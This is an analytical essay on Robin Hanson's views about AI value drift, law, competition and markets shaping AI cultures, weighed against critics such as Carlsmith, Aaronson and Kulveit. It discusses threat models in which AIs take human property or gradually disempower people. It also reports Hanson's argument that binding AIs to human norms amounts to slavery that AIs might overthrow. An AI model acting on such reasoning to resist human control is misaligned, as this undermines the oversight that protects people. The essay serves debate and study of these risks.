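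Carlsmith thinks Hanson takes for granted that the law will still protect people when AIs have most of the hard power. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* offers a first approximation of when AIs strong enough to take human property would do so. If V is what the property is worth to them, C is the cost of taking it, and H is the value of anything its human owner might produce with it, they gain by taking it when

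V − C > H

Better AIs would gain more from taking human property, because they can do more with the same land or energy. Hanson's argument therefore requires that they also lose a lot by taking it. He thinks they would, because AIs who robbed humans would weaken the law that protects their own property.

That is a real deterrent, but laws can treat groups very differently. Colonial governments often protected settlers' property carefully while taking land from the people already living there. Retirees today are also safer than humans would be among AIs, since workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, while no AI expects to become human. Hanson sees part of this problem. In *Seek Peace, Not Values* he recommends that humans and robots live intermingled and share the same institutions, so that alliances include both, and he concedes that robots' values make some difference.

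In a 2023 conversation with Hanson, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a country's culture affects what its laws become, so a Jewish family thinking of moving back to Europe in the 1930s would have been unwise to look only at the laws then in force. Hanson answered that competition and law keep large companies in line even when they don't share the public's values. Aaronson replied that companies consist of people, whom a court can hold responsible. Hanson thinks courts could also hold AIs responsible, but the courts would need enough power to enforce their judgments.

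### Partiality and the quiet civilization

In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson says the best single explanation for the range of opinion is that some people "other" the AIs more, treating them as outsiders to be feared. He told Mowshowitz that favouring one's family or region makes evolutionary sense because it spreads one's own genes or memes (ideas and habits that people copy). Favouring one's own generation over later ones, or people on Earth over descendants who settle in space, does not. He says the same of favouring biological minds over AIs, because AIs could carry on human institutions and even human quarrels.

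He also fears what it would take to prevent strange descendants. A world government would have to control change everywhere and could never safely let colonists leave for another star. Humanity would then become what he calls a "quiet" civilization, confined to the solar system and slowly decaying. He would rather have descendants who spread across a million galaxies, even if their values were very different from his.

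Mowshowitz was happy to be partial in this way and thought indifference would be worse. One of Hanson's readers attacked the evolutionary argument, saying that animals that adopted infants at random from their whole species would raise many "descendants", but selection would not favour the habit. Aaronson said that facts about evolution cannot establish which partialities people ought to have. He also distinguished wanting one's group to dominate from wanting it to survive, which far more people would defend.

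Much of the fear of AI is about sudden catastrophe rather than gradual change in values. When values change slowly, each generation lives out its life and can argue with the next, whereas people killed by an AI lose everything at once. Lantz compares such catastrophes to rocks in front of a canoe, which the crew has reason to avoid whatever shore it is heading for. Hanson doesn't want anyone killed either, but he expects law and competition to prevent it. His charge of prejudice therefore depends on his arguments about law and competition. If those arguments fail, people have good reason to be suspicious of AIs.

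Carlsmith also argues that the claim about human drift counts against Hanson. If human values, left alone, would change until our descendants built a world that was worthless to us even on full reflection, anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to control it more. Hanson often points out that we are glad our ancestors did not stop us from becoming what we are. Carlsmith replies that almost any creature is glad of the process that produced it, including beings who wanted as much suffering as possible.

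Hanson can still argue that so much control is impossible or too dangerous. It is doubtful that it is impossible. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AI with general human abilities would make it feasible to preserve a chosen set of values for millions of years. Hanson accepted in 2018 that designers might protect an AI's values from change, and that a world government might hold off competition. His argument about danger is stronger, and Carlsmith shares some of his discomfort about controlling the future.

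### Accepting one drift and fearing the other

Hanson told others to accept value drift in AIs, but since 2024 he has feared it in human culture. These positions are more consistent than they seem, because he judges change by whether it is adaptive, not by how closely the results resemble present values. In his conversation with Grace, his most confident prediction was that our descendants would be adapted to their circumstances. He expects competition to keep AIs adapted, but he fears for human culture because he thinks selection among cultures has weakened.

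Hanson has changed his mind about value drift. In 2018 he called it one of the "possibly lamentable facts of life that we cannot change", and quoted a prayer for serenity. In 2023 he told Mowshowitz that even if the economy doubled every year, its dominant actors would still be adapting. A year later he argued that norms could not keep up with an economy that took about twenty years to double. Both claims can be true only if AIs, or whoever else dominates the faster economy, adapt far better than people do now.

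Hanson's prediction about descendants still holds in one sense, since whoever is alive in the distant future will have had ancestors who survived. But this is close to true by definition, and it doesn't mean that anything of the present civilization will last. Hanson now warns that civilizations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. AIs may have the same problem. If they learn their norms from a maladaptive culture, they start with its faults, and if a few like-minded companies train most of them, there may be too little variety for selection to be effective.

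Adaptiveness is a reasonable minimum standard, because values that die out have no further effect, but it isn't enough by itself. An AI that filled the galaxies with paperclips would be extremely successful at persisting and growing. Hanson told Grace that this was a cartoonish extreme that no plausible evolution would produce. But he too wants more from the future than survival. When Mowshowitz asked what would make him regret AI, he said that vast uniformity would disappoint him and that he hoped for something complex and interesting.

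Hanson also needs a way to tell descendants from mere successors. If AIs count as descendants because they inherit human music, humour and law, then resemblance to present values still matters, at least in broad terms. He discussed this with Grace using music as an example. A person might accept the loss of a song if hip hop survived, the loss of hip hop if music survived, or even the loss of music if people still enjoyed something equally complex and skilful. He said it bothered him that he knew of no principle for deciding where to stop.

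## Whether markets for AI could end the drift

Hanson has spent years collecting possible cures for cultural drift. In *The End of Culture* (July 2026), he calls two of them terrible or infeasible: a collapse to the harsh conditions of past centuries, and a division of the world into many isolated units. Either would restart the old kind of selection. The alternative is to steer culture on purpose. People would have to learn how to manage cultures, adopt governments that achieve the goals voters set, and come to value adaptation. He thinks all three must happen, in any order, and that changing values will be the hardest.

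### Steering human culture

Hanson would start with companies. He says cultural decay is the main way firms now lose value, so learning to monitor and repair a company's culture could be very profitable, and the method might then work on something larger. But corporate turnarounds often fail, and a reader who had worked with several companies told him it was almost always easier to build a new company than to repair an old one. Another reader noted that a company can define its members, leaders and aims, whereas a modern society can't easily decide who should steer it or what counts as adaptation.

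Hanson doubts that existing governments could do the steering. His example in the interview with Ivan is China, whose leaders have unusual power over how people live and surely know that births are falling, yet do too little to solve the problem. He suggests two replacements. Under for-profit governance, a company would run a town or country as a business. Under futarchy, his own proposal, citizens vote on goals and betting markets choose policies. Traders estimate how well the country will meet a goal with and without a policy, and the policy passes if the estimate with it is higher.

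A small group could use a similar market to guide its culture, giving its leaders a reason to care about results they will never see. A religious community of 5,000 people, for example, might measure success by how many people will follow its way of life in 300 years. Traders would buy and sell an asset that will pay according to that number. Suppose the current price implies 20,000. If the leaders helped young couples buy houses near their parents and the estimate rose to 24,000, the leaders would earn a bonus. If they instead opened a boarding school that traders expected to draw children away, the estimate might fall to 15,000 and they might lose their jobs.

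The traders won't see it either, so they can profit only by selling to later traders, and distant payoffs are worth little today. When Ivan asked why markets are so short-sighted, Hanson blamed the law. He said a British court ruling in the late 1800s stopped people from creating foundations that mainly reinvest their returns. Without such limits, he thinks, these foundations would grow until they pushed the interest rate r down to the economy's growth rate g. A claim on a fixed share of the economy T years from now is worth

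((1 + g)/(1 + r))ᵀ

times as much as the same share today. With growth of 3%, interest of 5% and a wait of 300 years, that is about 0.3%. If r fell to equal g, the claim would keep its full value. Hanson's reform could therefore make very long bets much more attractive, but somebody would first have to win the change in the law.

Competent government would still need a goal that people accept. Few people care much about the adaptive success of their group, and Hanson says a taboo on "social Darwinism" makes that goal hard even to propose. A futarchy with the goal of preventing drift might tax some habits or make people watch certain films, and he expects people would abandon the goal once such measures became a nuisance. He therefore looks for a goal people would hold sacred and be ashamed to drop, such as getting a million people to live in space or making humans immortal. Either would take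 much longer if civilization collapsed, so a government committed to one of them would have to prevent collapse. Preserving nature would not work as a goal, because a shrinking civilization could still achieve it.

These substitutes are ingenious but imprecise. If machines learn to build space settlements cheaply, the million settlers could arrive early while human norms keep drifting. In a summary line on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in April 2025, Hanson gives futarchy only an "off chance" of solving cultural drift.

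He has also proposed letting capitalism run more of life. *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary*, a post on the same blog from about February 2025, explains that marriage and friendship are voluntary but not capitalist in his sense, because for-profit organizations don't direct them. Where such organizations are in charge, share prices, hostile takeovers and performance measures put pressure on bad practices. His most provocative example, in the interview with Ivan, is a for-profit orphanage that could sell the children it raised when they turned 18. Such orphanages would try many ways of raising children, including ways that current norms condemn, and keep the profitable ones. A business could then decide to change a norm that no couple can change alone. A milder version would give parents a sellable share of the taxes their children later pay. Hanson knows that most people hate the idea of markets running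 such things.

### What digital minds would change

In his July 2024 essay *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson asks whether AIs and brain emulations would avoid cultural drift. He expects them to face much stronger selection. Suppose a digital mind costs $10,000 a year to run and earns $50,000. Its owner can profit by copying it, and so can everyone else with suitable hardware. Because minds can be copied faster than the economy grows, the supply of workers outruns demand and earnings fall towards $10,000. Human wages have avoided this fall in recent centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population could.

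One reader wondered how poverty or disease could threaten minds in a virtual world. Poverty alone is enough, because at subsistence wages a mind that does slightly worse than its rivals can't pay for its hardware and stops running.

Cheaper travel and communication would keep pushing digital minds towards a monoculture, but different groups might manage the transition from humans to digital minds differently, which would add variety. Hanson doesn't say which effect would be larger. Present-day AI gives some reason to expect uniformity. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, note that reliance on generative AI can reduce cultural variety, especially in creative work, and they model when this could slow human cultural evolution. But they study people who use AI, and a society of AIs might behave differently.

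Hanson expects internal drift among digital minds to be much like that in humans, since they would probably inherit our reluctance to change and our admiration for cultural activists. Their circumstances would change much faster, perhaps with an economy that doubled every few months, so he compares their rates of selection and drift with that pace of change rather than with calendar time.

Hanson told Ivan that AI would plausibly fix only one of the four conditions, and that even this extra selection would act on individual minds. That is a serious limitation. Suppose all digital minds share a norm that workers should train for years before starting a job. Poverty would remove the slow learners but leave the norm in place, because no group would follow a different one.

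It is also unclear how drift would affect AIs, which don't have a fertility problem. A reader raised this under one of Hanson's posts in about July 2025. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that drift causes many kinds of maladaptation and that AIs will plausibly suffer from it too unless they do something big to solve it.

### Letting markets govern AIs

By late July 2026 Hanson was "a bit more optimistic". In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he observes that people who strongly oppose letting capitalism control more of human life seem more willing to let it control AIs. Companies may not breed and sell children, but they already create, copy and replace AI models. If they still do so when AIs can do all human work, each firm will be able to change the norms its AIs share to beat its competitors. Competing firms could then supply some of the variety that his earlier analysis left in doubt.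 But they would have to differ in the norms that matter, and *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary* had already warned that more capitalism could fail if the whole world shared the same bad norms.

Hanson thinks people could block this solution by loving or fearing AIs too much. Those who love them too much might give them rights and protect them from market pressure, as societies protect humans. Those who fear them might pass laws that tie them to human culture, which would prevent markets from evolving better-adapted AI cultures. He hopes for an attitude in between, with AIs "neither sacred nor Satanic".

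The second attitude is the basis of his claim that AI safety work has a neglected downside. If developers force AIs to follow human norms, AI culture will decline along with human culture. The 2024 essay adds that such control could amount to slavery, which might leave humans worse off if the AIs eventually overthrew it.

AIs could be aligned without copying a whole culture, faults included. Hanson says cultures can differ on thousands of dimensions, and a rule against killing people or stealing from them restricts only a few. Firms could still vary the rest. Barring AIs from owning property or choosing their work would limit variation more, since AIs could then hardly form separate groups with their own norms. Hanson also relies on law to protect humans from AIs, so he needs AIs to share at least the norms that keep the law working.

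Hanson's hopes that AI could fix cultural drift have risen and fallen. In July 2024 he said that if digital minds might fix it, that was a reason to prefer them. By about February 2025 he counted AI among the approaches that could at best supplement his main three, because it would strengthen selection without directly addressing the rest of the problem. *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* calls digital minds "the most likely fix scenario", though he thought they would probably arrive too late. After the more optimistic post of 2026, a reader asked whether this was now his most plausible solution, and he answered that it was at least in the running. In October 2026 he was still writing about deliberate steering, in a post called "Directed Culture Trials".

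Hanson's 2026 post gives no new evidence about variety or drift among AIs. He is more hopeful because of his judgement about what the public will tolerate, and that tolerance could change quickly once AIs start to take people's jobs.

### Fitness for a market

A reader of the 2026 post complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" to mean several things. Hanson already tended to conflate a culture's spread with its members' success in leaving descendants, and the post adds a third meaning, an AI's ability to earn money for its owner and get copied as a result. A market for AIs directly selects only for earning money, which might not help humans survive.

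The Price equation shows how selection could even work against humans. Let h measure how well an AI culture supports human survival, and suppose two AI cultures start at the same size. The first has an h of 0.3 and grows by a factor of 1.2 because it is more profitable. The second has an h of 0.8 and shrinks to 0.8 times its original size. The average h falls from 0.55 to 0.50 in one period, although h has not changed within either culture. Stronger selection would make the average fall faster. If profitable AI cultures were also good for people, the same process would raise it, so the outcome depends on whether customers, owners and laws make looking after humans profitable.

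Strong competition may not even help the AIs themselves persist in the long term. Tan (2026) argues in *The sterile society* that systems under competitive pressure pursue easily measured proxies for their goals, which brings short-term success but removes the variety they need to adapt later. In Hanson's terms, stronger selection would use up variety. Hanson could answer that long-term investors would favour AI firms that keep some variety in reserve, but he also says that the law has prevented the kind of foundation that would take such a long view.

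Mike Randolph argued, in a comment written with AI help, that the AIs under selection would also change the markets, products and habits that select them, so they would have no fixed standard to adapt to. Firms have always changed the markets they compete in, and Hanson thinks business culture has still evolved well, so this problem isn't fatal by itself. It becomes dangerous when the winners can change the rules. Myerson (2026), in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that AI could concentrate global power in a way that undermines vital political institutions. If a few winners could keep out new competitors, the selection that Hanson relies on would also weaken.

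In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how humans could lose control without any AI rebellion. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests because they depended on people to work, make decisions and create things. As AIs become better and cheaper at these tasks, competition pushes decision-makers to use fewer humans, because those who refuse lose to rivals. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits, for example, has less reason to look after its citizens. Companies that gain from replacing people can spend their profits on influencing politics and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. People may then be unable to reverse the process.

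Hanson's proposed cure is close to the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe. Both expect competition to favour AIs over humans, and neither expects a sudden takeover, so Hanson's case against foom doesn't answer their argument. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, adds that AI's influence on culture is especially hard to resist because it changes the values people would use to recognize that they were losing control.

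Rich countries support many people who are too old or ill to work, so Kulveit and colleagues may exaggerate how much good treatment depends on being useful. But those people can vote, and they have the same ties to workers that make Hanson's retirees safer than humans would be among AIs.

### Who would benefit

Hanson says that most workers would lose their wages. In *AI is Acceleration* he expects human wages to fall to the subsistence level of AIs, well below what a human needs. In the earlier example, a person who needs $25,000 a year can't live on the $10,000 that keeps a digital mind running. Anyone without enough property would need public support or the insurance Hanson recommends, in place before the change came.

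Hanson counts AIs as descendants, so he sees the longer-term loss of control as normal. Descendants have always ended up more capable than their living ancestors and won most conflicts with them, yet ancestors still made great sacrifices for them. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* he says he finds it inexplicable that people expect AIs to exterminate humans. A reader replied that a highly adaptive culture would not let weak neighbours keep useful resources. Past descendants were also human, unlike AIs, so humanity continued even when the old lost every conflict with them.

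Hanson's better answer is that things cannot stay as they are. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, a podcast interview about what should come after humanity, Faggella summarizes Hanson's warning that without a radical change of course, the present world order will probably collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor. If that successor is a society like the Amish, much of what people now value may be lost. Hanson says his main request is to keep later civilizations from throwing away cherished parts of the present culture. AIs that learned from human books and worked in human institutions might well keep more science and open inquiry than the Amish would.

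This is a good reason to compare AI with what would otherwise happen rather than with an imaginary future in which nothing is lost, but it doesn't show that the market would keep the right things. Hanson told Ivan he was not convinced that capitalism favors open inquiry, and advised people to package whatever they cherish with something adaptive that will help it survive. A reader of *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* imagined a future of spotless, empty houses, kept by AIs that value only housekeeping. A Stone Age visitor to the modern world would at least find families and love. If drift ended because minds like these replaced humans, Hanson's technical problem would be solved, but few of the people he is trying to persuade would have reason to be glad.

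Events in 2026 make Hanson's solution look more feasible but less urgent. AI already does a growing share of research, which weakens his forecast that innovation will halt as population falls. His hope that human-level AI will arrive before civilization declines is therefore more realistic than it was in 2024. But if AIs keep innovation going, people have more time to try reversible remedies before they let AI cultures evolve freely.

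AI companies train models on written statements of values, and governments are debating how to keep humans in control. Hanson would see much of this as the binding he warns against. According to *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, the institute has declared that AIs must not receive legal personhood and that designers should not build AIs that deserve it. This would block one of the two attitudes Hanson fears, since AIs without rights have no legal protection from the market. But it would also rule out the independent digital minds whose cultures he hopes will evolve. Written values are less of an obstacle to him if rival companies write different ones, because their AIs would then differ in at least some norms that selection could act on.
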